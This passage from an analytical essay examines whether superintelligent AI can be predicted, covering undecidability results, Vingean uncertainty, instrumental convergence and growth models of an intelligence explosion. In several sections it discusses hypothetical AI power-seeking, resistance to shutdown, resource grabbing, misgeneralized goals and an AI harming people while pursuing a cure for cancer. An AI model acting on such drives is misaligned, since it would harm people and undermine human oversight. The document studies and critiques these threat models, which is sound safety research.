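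*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) illustrates the theorem with the function that adds one to a number. No checker can tell for every program whether it adds one. Given any program and an input for it, we can write a second program that runs the first on that input, ignores the result, and then adds one to a number the user has typed. The second program adds one if the first stops, and otherwise never gives an answer. A perfect checker for adding one would therefore tell us whether any given program stops, which Turing proved no general method can do. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) uses the same construction to show that no general method can decide whether an AI model's outputs will always satisfy a given judge.

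These theorems apply even to an ability as simple as adding one, so they don't single out superintelligence. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) stresses that Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but doesn't prevent us from settling the matter for any particular one. Yampolskiy quotes Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian, who write that Turing and Alonzo Church showed that we cannot ensure certain properties of an algorithm without running it. This is too strong as a general statement, because engineers regularly prove that a particular program will never divide by zero before anyone runs it.

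Self-improvement weakens this reply, because a machine that rewrites itself becomes a new program each time. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that someone might verify one fixed, finite system at one moment, though the checking could take impractically long. The paper then applies Rice's theorem to the property of remaining safe after a change. It follows that no algorithm can tell, for every system that is safe now, whether its next modification will leave it safe. Having a more capable AI do the checking doesn't help, since someone would have to check that AI too.

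Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behavior has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety, which goes beyond what the theorem proves. Engineers could send a self-modifying program's output through a fixed filter that blocks every number above 100. The program could keep changing its behavior forever, and the filtered output would still never exceed 100. Gumbau Mezquita discusses such filters, called shields, and fairly classifies them as a sacrifice of generality. But this means designers can make a machine somewhat more predictable by restricting what it can do. How much they would have to restrict it to get a useful guarantee is a hard engineering problem.

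Another theorem, from Legg (2018), *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, is about programs that read a sequence of zeros and ones and guess the next digit. For any such predictor, there is a sequence that it gets wrong every time. A program only slightly longer than the predictor can produce this sequence by running the predictor and writing down the opposite of each guess. If we measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that will do the job, a predictor able to learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must itself be about that complex, even with unlimited time and data.

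This doesn't prove that we can't predict minds more complex than our own, because Legg also proves that very simple predictors can learn some sequences of any complexity. For example, if a sequence starts with a million random binary digits and continues with zeros forever, a predictor that always guesses zero will be wrong about half the time at first, and then never again. So an agent's complexity doesn't determine whether we can predict it. A child who hears each guess before choosing a digit can make even a superintelligence guess wrong every time.

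Computational irreducibility, Wolfram's term for processes that one can't generally predict without running them, also occurs in quite simple systems. His standard examples are rows of black and white cells in which a one-line rule sets each cell's next color from the colors around it. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, whom Yampolskiy quotes, merged blocks of cells into single larger cells and found that, for some of these processes, they could predict the large-scale pattern using rules that left out the small-scale detail. So even a process that has no goal can have predictable results when its individual steps are unpredictable.

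### Being surer of the result than of the moves

There is a further reason to expect predictable results when an agent is good at achieving its goal. LessWrong's entry *Vingean uncertainty* defines the term as our state of mind about a sufficiently intelligent program, when we become less confident about its exact actions but more confident about their final outcome.

The Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, puts numbers on this. It converts a difference in ratings into an expected score, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

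1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

For equal players this comes to 0.5. With a gap of 400 rating points it is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. With a gap of 800 it is 1/1.01, or about 0.99, so the stronger player should score about 99 points over a hundred games. Suppose the weaker player has a one in three chance of guessing each of the stronger player's moves, independently of the others. The chance of guessing forty moves in a row is then about one in twelve billion billion. The weaker player can therefore predict the match score almost exactly but has practically no chance of predicting every move of a single game that long.

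You can be more confident of a result than of the moves that lead to it. *Vingean uncertainty* explains this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. In each position, you assign a probability to every legal move Deep Blue could make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. Your expectations about the next move are therefore the same for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you suspect that it has found something you missed, whereas you assume that the same move from RandomBlue is a random blunder.

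Nobody can calculate every consequence of every chess move, so knowing that Deep Blue chooses its moves well adds to what you can infer about the result from the moves themselves. If you could do the full calculation, your beliefs about the moves would already determine your beliefs about the result.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute apply the point to superintelligence on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. To the question *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, they answer that it is impossible only in some respects. They could not predict the moves of Stockfish 17, a leading chess engine, but they could easily predict that it would beat them. Similarly, they argue, the smarter an AI is, the easier it is to predict that it will reach "whatever destination" it was steering toward.

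The weak spot in this argument is the word "whatever". We know what Stockfish is steering toward because its programmers chose the goal and the rules of chess define winning. Suppose instead that we know only that a program is superb at achieving its goal on a chessboard. We think there is a 60% chance that its goal is to win and a 40% chance that its goal is to lose, in which case it will resign at once. Against an opponent 800 points weaker, its expected score is 0.6 × 0.99, or about 0.59. However much stronger the program becomes, its expected score can't rise above 0.6, because greater strength doesn't reduce our uncertainty about its goal. Yampolskiy notes that in most real cases people may not know an AI's overall goal precisely, or may know it only in terms such as "make the world better".

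Knowing an agent's goal also isn't enough to predict effects that the goal doesn't mention. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, quotes an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. People ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and within weeks it has given tumors to every living person because this is the fastest way to test its drugs. A prediction that it would find a cure quickly would have been correct, but it wouldn't have helped anyone decide whether to switch the machine on, because it left out how the machine would find the cure.

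### What might be predicted without predicting moves

In 1998 Bostrom made some predictions about the world after a singularity that don't depend on knowing any of a superintelligence's moves. He expected a superintelligence to start a wave of colonization that would spread through space in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He doubted there would be several independent competitors, but if there were, he expected economic rationality to make parts of their behavior predictable. He also thought a superintelligence's technology would let it arrange the world as it liked, so its values would determine how the world ended up.

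One could then list the values that influential people were likely to hold when the first superintelligence arrived, and treat each as leading to its own final state. He wrote that a superintelligence might in principle want to turn the universe into park benches, but that it was hard to imagine why anyone would build one that did. Even if we knew what a superintelligence valued, we might find it hard to work out the final state. If it valued pleasure, for example, it isn't obvious which arrangement of matter would contain the most.

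This third prediction assumes that the builders can give a superintelligence the values they intend. Bostrom granted in 1998 that a serious mistake might prevent this, and he treated the assumption more cautiously in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). There he argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so we could not infer a machine's goals from its intelligence alone. An extremely intelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on a Philippine island. He proposed three other ways to predict what a superintelligence would do.

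The first is design. If designers can give a machine a stable goal, we can predict that the machine will pursue it. But developers train current AI systems instead of writing goals into them, and a system may learn a goal its trainers didn't intend. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys as well. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. He expects such mistakes to become less likely as systems train in a wider range of situations. That seems reasonable for keys and chests, but no training can include being the most powerful agent in the world.

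The second way is inheritance. A machine that began as a detailed copy of a human brain might keep that person's motives, even after improvements had made it superintelligent. Bostrom warns that the copying or the improvements could easily corrupt those motives. Someone who knew the original person would at least have a starting point for guessing, which nobody would have with a machine trained from scratch.

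The third way requires hardly any knowledge of the machine's final goals. Some things are useful for achieving almost any goal, so Bostrom expects most intelligent agents to want them. He calls them convergent instrumental values. An agent is usually more likely to reach its goal if it continues to exist, keeps that goal, thinks more clearly, has better technology and controls more resources. Greater intelligence makes these predictions more reliable, because a more intelligent agent is less likely to overlook what would help it.

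Stephen Omohundro (2007) had already argued for a similar list in *The Basic AI Drives*. He expected advanced AI systems of any design to improve themselves, protect their goals from interference and themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He uses "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so his predictions depend on what designers do. Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that most people have good reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

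This account of instrumental values gave Bostrom an argument for the wave of colonization he had predicted in 1998. Suppose a superintelligence has no rivals and cares only about what happens on its home planet. It could still use matter from elsewhere to build computers that improve its planning and defenses that protect the planet. Each extra star system might help only slightly, but with probes that copy themselves, reaching the next one would take very few resources. The superintelligence would therefore have reason to keep colonizing until the expansion of the universe had carried everything else out of reach. Even a machine whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips could use more resources to keep checking that it had made 32.

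Bostrom notes that the argument may fail if the superintelligence has rivals, if others have already taken the available resources, or if it lacks probes that take few resources to build. He also allows exceptions to the other items on his list. An agent with a reliable adviser may not need more intelligence of its own, and one that wants others to trust it may change its goals so that it will keep its promises. He does not claim to predict a superintelligence's specific actions, since it might acquire resources by a method we have never thought of, perhaps using undiscovered physics.

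*Vingean uncertainty* applies the same reasoning in reverse. If people found an enormous alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables, they could infer that the cables carried electrical power efficiently and that somebody very intelligent had built the machine, without knowing what the power was for. This partial understanding of a superhuman product relies on the alien engineers having needed some of the things that human engineers need.

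### Why a useful means may go unused

*Instrumental Convergence?* points out that Bostrom is humble about the ends a superintelligence might have but much less so about its means. Several philosophers think he should be humbler about the means too. Thorstad objects that Bostrom moves too quickly from claiming that something would help an agent reach its goal to claiming that the agent is likely to pursue it. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

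*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes this objection about self-preservation. Staying in operation may help an agent achieve one goal but conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. To predict whether the agent will resist being switched off, we need to know all its goals and how much weight it gives each. This makes Bostrom's third way much less attractive, since its appeal was that it required hardly any such knowledge.

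The objection shows that the prediction doesn't follow from usefulness alone, but the prediction could still be true. An agent that cared about human welfare would have a reason not to seize power, but we can't assume that a superintelligence would care enough. To support his more hopeful view, Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence seeking a cure for cancer, it would infect everyone with tumors. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. A chatbot's reply to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what a far more capable agent would do given the opportunity.

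Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to work out mathematically how much of Bostrom's claim is true. He assumes that an agent chooses whatever has the highest expected value by its own standards. To represent our ignorance of those standards, he assigns the agent random goals, so that every outcome is equally likely to be its favorite. Such an agent might face two doors, the first leading to a choice between outcomes A and B, and the second leading only to C. It would have a two-in-three chance of taking the first door. If the second door instead led to a choice between C and D, the odds would be even and we could not predict which door it would take.

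Tarsney proves that power, in several senses, is a convergent goal. But he also proves that in many situations no such notion of power can rank all of an agent's options unless we know something about its goals, so we can't use the theory to predict what the agent will choose. The theory is most predictive when one option offers absolute or nearly absolute power, because an agent that could bring about any outcome could not do better, by its own standards, by choosing another option. So instrumental convergence may be much more useful for predicting what an AI system would do if it could take over the world than for predicting which of two ordinary projects it would choose.

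That result seems to conflict with Thorstad's bank robbery example because the two define outcomes differently. If an agent cares only about where it ends up, absolute power gives it everything it could want. If it also cares how it gets there, seizing power rules out some outcomes, including all those in which it never took anything by force. Whether we should expect a superintelligence to seek power therefore depends partly on whether its goals include such constraints, which returns us to the problem of knowing its goals. Assuming random goals may also be misleading, because developers don't choose goals for AI systems at random.

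### No agreed picture of the outcome

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) argues that we don't even have clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes of recursive self-improvement. In October 2026 he attended an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, where his group had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. Some members proposed fixing weaknesses in computer security. Others wanted a deep understanding of how to align advanced AI with what is good for humanity. Another proposal was to make sure the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer suspected that the proposals differed so much because the participants were imagining different futures.

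Conitzer distinguishes three levels of what people imagine will happen if the process doesn't fizzle out. On the first, AI becomes a much stronger version of today's AI, which easily proves theorems and breaks into computers but acts on the physical world only through existing channels. On the second, it runs factories and robots and perhaps sends out probes, but still reasons in terms that people can follow. On the third, it thinks about the world in a fundamentally different way, and people see everything changing without understanding what is going on. Conitzer compares this to asking your dog whether you should move to Japan or Turkey, when the dog can tell you whether it wants dinner before its walk but can't help you choose a country.

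One workshop is weak evidence about a whole field, and Bostrom and Tarsney do provide frameworks of a kind. But Conitzer is right that their arguments don't tell us which level to expect. The chess argument applies to any machine that outperforms us, including a first-level machine that only proves theorems. Bostrom's wave of colonization would fit the second level or the third. Conitzer finds it hard to see how anyone would argue that the second is likely and the third is not. He notes that Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, of the AI company Anthropic, expect recursive improvement by itself to leave industry and markets much as they are at first, which sounds like neither the second level nor the third.

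Conitzer is also unsure that human understanding is universal, as Deutsch claims. He imagines aliens who have no intuitive feel for ordinary mechanics but can calculate the outcome of any mechanical experiment described to them. They might still never think of the wheel. Similarly, people may be able to predict the outcome of every experiment in quantum physics but unable to imagine much of what the theory makes possible.

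On the third level, Vingean uncertainty would give us little comfort, because we might be confident that a superintelligence would reach its goal but could not understand the goal even if it told us. Similarly, a dog may have learned that its owner's plans usually succeed, but it cannot understand that the current plan is to move to Japan.

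## Mathematical models of runaway self-improvement

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion left open how much better each machine would be than the last. Economists and computer scientists have tried to fill this gap with growth models, equations that relate how fast a quantity grows to its current size. These models address only the level of AI capability at a given date.

### The basic equation

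Let A stand for some measure of AI capability, such as how much work AI systems can do in a day on a fixed stock of computer chips. The usual model is

dA/dt = k × A^p.

The left side is the rate at which A grows. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent p determines how much existing capability helps produce more. Each doubling of A therefore takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before.

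| p | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Type of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times as long | A straight line |
| ½ | 1.41 times as long | Roughly the square of time |
| 1 | The same | Exponential |
| 2 | Half as long | Infinite at a finite date |

When p is 1, A grows like savings at a fixed interest rate. When p is between 0 and 1, A still rises without limit, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. When p is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took, so A doubles infinitely many times in a finite time.

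The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985, which the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, retells. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that AI systems running on those computers take over the research responsible for this. Once the computers are twice as fast, so are the AI researchers, and the next doubling takes only one year. The one after that takes six months, and so on. The total is

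2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

Each doubling takes half of the remaining time, so there is always time for another, and computers become infinitely fast at the end of the fourth year. This is the case where p is 2.

When an equation predicts that capability will become infinite by a finite date, mathematicians call that date a singularity, and Ord calls growth toward it singular growth. The usual view is that the equation would stop matching the world before then. It could still be a good model if it fitted while capability rose a millionfold and failed only afterwards.

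### AI systems as extra researchers

Nothing so far explains why p should have one value and not another. Most recent authors start from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

L is the number of researchers and δ is their basic productivity. The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, but λ is lower if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the old ones are used up.

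Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ × L^λ / A^β. If the number of researchers stays fixed, this rate keeps falling as A rises. Jones attributed the steady growth of modern economies to growth in the number of researchers.

AI could change this by doing the research itself. Suppose that AI systems do all of it, on a fixed stock of chips C, and that A measures how efficiently they use those chips. Doubling A then doubles the number of AI researchers that the chips can run, so L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

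dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β).

Replacing a fixed team of people with AI researchers raises the exponent p from 1 − β to 1 + λ − β. If λ is 1 and β is ½, for example, p rises from ½ to 1½. Each doubling then takes 0.71 times as long as the last, instead of 1.41 times as long with the fixed team. Ideas get harder to find at the same rate in both cases, but the AI workforce grows fast enough to make up for it.

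Progress speeds up by itself whenever λ is greater than β. Economists usually express this as a ratio, the returns to research:

r = λ / β.

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 but slows down if r is below 1, even when machines do all the research. Full automation therefore does not guarantee an explosion.

We can estimate r from history. When a technology has improved at a steady percentage rate, L^λ must have risen as fast as A^β, so r is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of L. If efficiency doubled three times while the number of researchers doubled twice, r is 1.5.

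This derivation works because A measures efficiency, which converts directly into a number of workers. Ord therefore says the model describes an efficiency explosion, not an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent whenever that was more productive.

### Fast growth that never becomes infinite

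In the standard equation, any growth faster than an exponential is singular. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of using a power of A. He replaces A^p with an arbitrary function f(A), so that dA/dt = f(A). Each small gain in capability then takes a time of 1/f(A) per unit gained, and adding up these times gives the time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞.

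Growth is singular if this integral is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition. The function f(A) must also stay above zero, because capability stops rising at any level where f(A) is zero.

Some functions make growth super-exponential without meeting the blow-up condition. The percentage growth rate keeps rising and A eventually overtakes every exponential, but A always remains finite. Ord's main example is dA/dt = A × log A, under which log A grows exponentially. If A starts at 10 and takes a year to reach 100, it reaches 10,000 after two years, 100 million after three, and a 1 followed by 1,024 zeros after ten.

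An equation like this could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as the group grew, because they could use one another's results. Kurzweil suggested the same equation in 2003, partly because he doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord thinks few cases would fall between exponential and singular growth in this way, since a modest rise in the difficulty of finding ideas would be enough to slow growth. His second correction makes such cases much more common.

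### Why generation time matters

In a differential equation model, each improvement immediately helps to produce the next. In practice, developers must design, train and test an AI system before it can do any research, so self-improvement happens in rounds. The length of a round is called the generation time.

Ord compares this to the howl of a microphone placed too near its loudspeaker. If the two were 30 meters apart, the volume would rise in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to travel from the loudspeaker back to the microphone. People can often ignore steps that short, but a round of AI development may take months.

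Suppose that each round raises A by A². Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million, but it is finite after every round. If the same rule operated continuously, A would be infinite by the end of the first round. Singular growth is impossible with a fixed generation time, however much each round adds, because only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date.

Ord proves that growth in rounds is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

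1. The generation times of all the rounds add up to a finite total.
2. Capability eventually passes every finite level.

For infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time, generation times must shrink toward zero fast enough. If the generations take 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year and so on, the total grows without limit, though very slowly. If they take 1 year, ¼ year, 1/9 year and so on, the total is only about 1.64 years.

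Two of Ord's examples show that the size of each improvement matters little to the theorem. In one, growth is not singular even though the nth round takes only 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 8, 2,048 and then, after just over two years, a number with 620 digits. In the other, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, and adds just 1/n to A. This growth is singular, but all the rounds together take about a hundred years, and A rises by only about 10 in the first ten. People living through that first decade would find the non-singular process far more alarming, so whether growth is singular is a poor guide to how dramatic it would be on a human timescale.

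The first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, shows how generation time affects how fast a chain reaction grows. According to *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because the reaction depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that uranium's fission products release after a delay. If the reaction had not depended on delayed neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same multiplier.

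### A floor of one month

Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. If Solomonoff's example is changed so that no doubling can take less than a month, perhaps because a new chip or model takes at least that long to make, the first five doublings still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1½ months, and computers are then 32 times as fast as at first. The sixth would have taken about three weeks, but it now takes a month, as does every later doubling.

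From then on, growth is exponential, so speed stays finite but still rises quickly. At the end of the fourth year, when computers would have become infinitely fast without the floor, they are between 64 and 128 times as fast as at the start. Doubling every month multiplies their speed by 4,096 over the next year, so by the end of the fifth year they are more than 260,000 times as fast as at the start.

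This works out so neatly because each of Solomonoff's rounds produces exactly one doubling. If rounds took a month and each multiplied A by more than the last, growth would stay super-exponential but never become infinite. If each round added only a fixed amount, A would rise in a straight line. Ord finds it quite plausible that each round would add a fixed proportion, and describes an explosion that would go through four phases:

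1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at today's sort of pace.
2. AI systems take over more of the work and generation times fall, so growth is super-exponential.
3. Generation times reach their floor, and growth is exponential again but much faster than before.
4. Capability approaches some ceiling, and growth levels off.

The minimum time for each loop of self-improvement depends on which part of AI development is being improved. Developers can revise the software around a model in seconds, but training a better model takes months, and designing a successor to today's chipmaking machines takes decades. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon if everything else stays the same, because each covers only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research.

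### Hanson's objection and the estimates

In 1998 Hanson objected that more capable researchers need not produce faster progress. Average IQ scores had risen steadily for a century without accelerating. Computers had helped engineers for decades without accelerating Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. He wrote that engineers' design tasks had become harder as the engineers got smarter.

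Yudkowsky replied that neither example involved feedback. Rising IQ scores did not improve whatever was raising them, and better chips did not improve the brains of chip designers. This was slightly too strong, because better chips can run better design software. But people still had to do much of the work, so the effective number of researchers did not rise in proportion to chip speed.

The exponent β in the growth model already accounts for Hanson's point. His objection prevents an explosion only if β is larger than λ, and the history of chips suggests that tasks can get much harder without β exceeding λ. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping Moore's law going took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Effort therefore doubled a little over four times, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, which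 gives an r of about 5. This overstates the returns to labor alone, because the measure of effort includes spending on equipment, but it is far above 1. So chips, Hanson's best example of diminishing returns, might still have improved explosively if they could have done the research.

AI research has a shorter record, and the estimates are less clear. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compares a new estimate with earlier ones by Ege Erdil and colleagues, by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

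| Area of research | Estimate by | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Efficiency of running AI models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

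Four of the five central estimates are above 1, which counts against Hanson. But only one of the ranges is entirely above 1, so he could still have been right about AI.

### How fast the explosion would be

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use Ho and Whitfill's figures to build a timetable. The team includes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft as well as academics. Averaged over three areas of AI research, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of software quality therefore takes 2^(−0.39), or about 76%, of the time the last one took. They assume that the first doubling after full automation takes 4.5 months, which is roughly the recent pace. About 17 months after full automation, progress would be ten times as fast as it is today.

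If the series continues forever, it adds up to less than 19 months. Under the same calculation, then, progress is ten times as fast in month 17 and infinitely fast less than two months later. Chan and colleagues say the model breaks down in this limit, and they offer the timetable only on the condition that r stays the same and no other bottleneck appears.

An estimate of r can show that progress would accelerate, but not how soon we would notice, because the timetable also depends on the individual values of λ and β. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, although researchers are usually assumed to get in one another's way, which would keep λ at or below 1. If λ and β were both half as large, r would be unchanged, but the same calculation would give about 32 months for a tenfold speed-up.

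The published values of r may be too high, because researchers measured them during years when AI companies were also buying far more chips, and some of the progress credited to better software may have depended on those chips. The values may also be too low, because most of them leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and they can't capture the possibility that one brilliant AI researcher is worth more than any number of mediocre ones. Chan and colleagues list further problems with the data that could bias the result either way, such as measuring research effort by counting authors on published papers.

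*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research outside software as well. In the model, progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. If these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, growth may explode even if software research alone would not have exploded. In one simple simulation, full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. This singularity is a mathematical infinity, so by Ord's argument the six-year figure should be read as a sign of very fast growth rather than as the date of a particular event.

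### Better workers and more of them

In Jones's equation, enough bad researchers can always replace a good one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The objection applies equally to copies of a weak AI system.

Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it gets from each unit of computing power on those tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do limit progress. In a restaurant where a person must taste every dish, for example, faster machines for chopping and frying soon make no difference, because everyone is waiting for the taster. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of computing power is spread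 over more tasks. The restaurant then has a few machines that can do every job, including the tasting, but they never get faster, so the number of meals is still limited.

Each of the two has its own version of r. For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates that the work AI does per unit of computing power has been growing at a rate of 0.92 a year and research effort at 0.86, which gives an r of 1.07. Each doubling of research effort thus makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of two needed to keep the explosion going.

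Tadepalli measures capability by the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, based on how long a skilled person takes to do them. Under the paper's assumptions, each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the research work that people still have to do. This gives a central estimate of 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

Tadepalli then drew all the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49% chance of an intelligence explosion, because the inputs came from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, which is too noisy to support a precise probability. The more robust result is that efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, compared with only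 24% for all the other inputs together.

### Waiting for chips, training runs and colleagues

AI systems that do research need computing power for experiments as well as to run, and Tadepalli's model leaves experiments out. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion if useful experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms alone would not solve this, because they would improve experiments and training runs equally. But developers can already predict some features of large models from very small ones, and AI systems might get better at this. Nobody yet knows which effect is stronger, and the answer could determine whether an explosion happens.

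Training runs are another reason to doubt the 17-month timetable. The longest can take three months or more. By the time progress is ten times as fast as today, software quality would be doubling about every two weeks. If each improvement still had to wait for a three-month training run, every new model would have to be about a hundred times better than the last. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could improve the same model repeatedly after its main training, or shorten the runs by making training more efficient, but they admit that it is unclear how much either could help.

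In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that the equation in Jones's model unrealistically allows progress to be as fast as one likes, given enough researchers. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over. Similarly, a million AI researchers are useful only if they can divide up the work, avoid repeating it and combine their results.

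Better coordination tools could raise the number of researchers who can usefully work at once. Trammell argues that the outcome depends on how fast these tools improve. If they improve at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual predictions hold. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion still occurs, but more slowly. If they improve more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely. An r below 1 would therefore rule out an explosion in Trammell's model when other inputs are fixed, but an r above 1 would not guarantee one.

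Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the case for such explosions rests on growth assumptions without enough support. That criticism still applies to any confident timetable, but it applies less to the modest claim that an explosion is possible, since most of the central estimates of r are now above 1 and nobody has shown that the other bottlenecks would prevent one. Even without an explosion, people might not have much time. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

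### Amounts and speeds

In most of these models, a thousandfold rise in A means that the same chips can run a thousand times as many researchers. This is close to Vinge's weak superhumanity, spread across a huge workforce. The equations have no separate term for a qualitatively better mind. When Chan and colleagues apply the model to more capable systems, they assume that each gain in capability equals a proportional increase in the number of researchers, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". Tadepalli models an AI system that surpasses the best human researcher at some task as one that does the task more efficiently.

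Sandberg noticed the same gap in 2010, in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes. There were several models of accelerating growth but hardly any of an intelligence explosion. Sandberg thought that modeling one would require an understanding of superhuman minds, or at least some way to bound what they could do. Ord still lists the problem as open in 2026.

These models therefore bear on unpredictable results only in terms of how much capability there will be and how soon. Two people could agree on every value of A even if one expects a million tireless researchers with ordinary ideas and the other expects a single mind with incomprehensible ones.

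## Why the timing of a runaway would be hard to foresee

In the growth equations, progress is smooth, so each choice of λ and β gives a single date for infinite capability. Real improvements arrive one at a time, at irregular intervals. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) keep the feedback of those equations but make the arrival of each improvement random. They present their figures as illustrations, not forecasts. "Explosion" again means the moment when capability in the model becomes infinite.

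### Improvements that arrive at random

Waiting for an improvement in this model is like waiting for a radioactive atom to decay. However long the wait has already lasted, the chance that it ends today is the same. When an improvement arrives, it multiplies capability A by 1 + h. The average wait for the next one is proportional to 1/A^ε, where ε is λ − β, so each improvement changes the average wait by the factor

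q = (1 + h)^(−ε).

If ε is positive, q is below 1 and the waits get shorter. Suppose that the first wait averages m months. The second then averages mq, the third mq², and the total averages

m + mq + mq² + … = m / (1 − q).

This is finite, so infinitely many improvements arrive in a finite time. Li and colleagues prove that in their model an explosion is certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise, so chance affects only the date of an explosion.

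For waits of this kind, the standard deviation equals the average. The waits are independent, so their variances add up to m²/(1 − q²). Dividing the standard deviation of the total by its average gives the relative spread:

√((1 − q) / (1 + q)).

The spread in timing is small when q is close to 1, because short and long waits mostly cancel out. It is large when progress depends on a few big improvements, because a slow start can delay everything.

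### An example with improvements of 10%

Li and colleagues take λ and β from Chan and colleagues, which makes ε 0.39, and start from the same pace of one doubling every 4.5 months. The 4.5 months is only a proxy, because progress already speeds up during the first doubling, which takes 4.36 months on average with improvements of 10%.

At the starting pace, the natural logarithm of A rises by 0.693/4.5, or 0.154, a month. A 10% improvement raises it by 0.0953, so about 1.62 improvements arrive each month at first, and m is 0.619 months, or 19 days. The factor q is 1.1^(−0.39), or 0.9635, which makes each wait 3.6% shorter on average than the one before. The average time to the explosion is therefore

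0.619 / (1 − 0.9635) = 17.0 months,

and the relative spread is

√(0.0365 / 1.9635) = 0.136,

or about 2.3 months. Li and colleagues' own tables give the same mean and spread, and put the explosion between 13.4 and 21.0 months with 90% probability.

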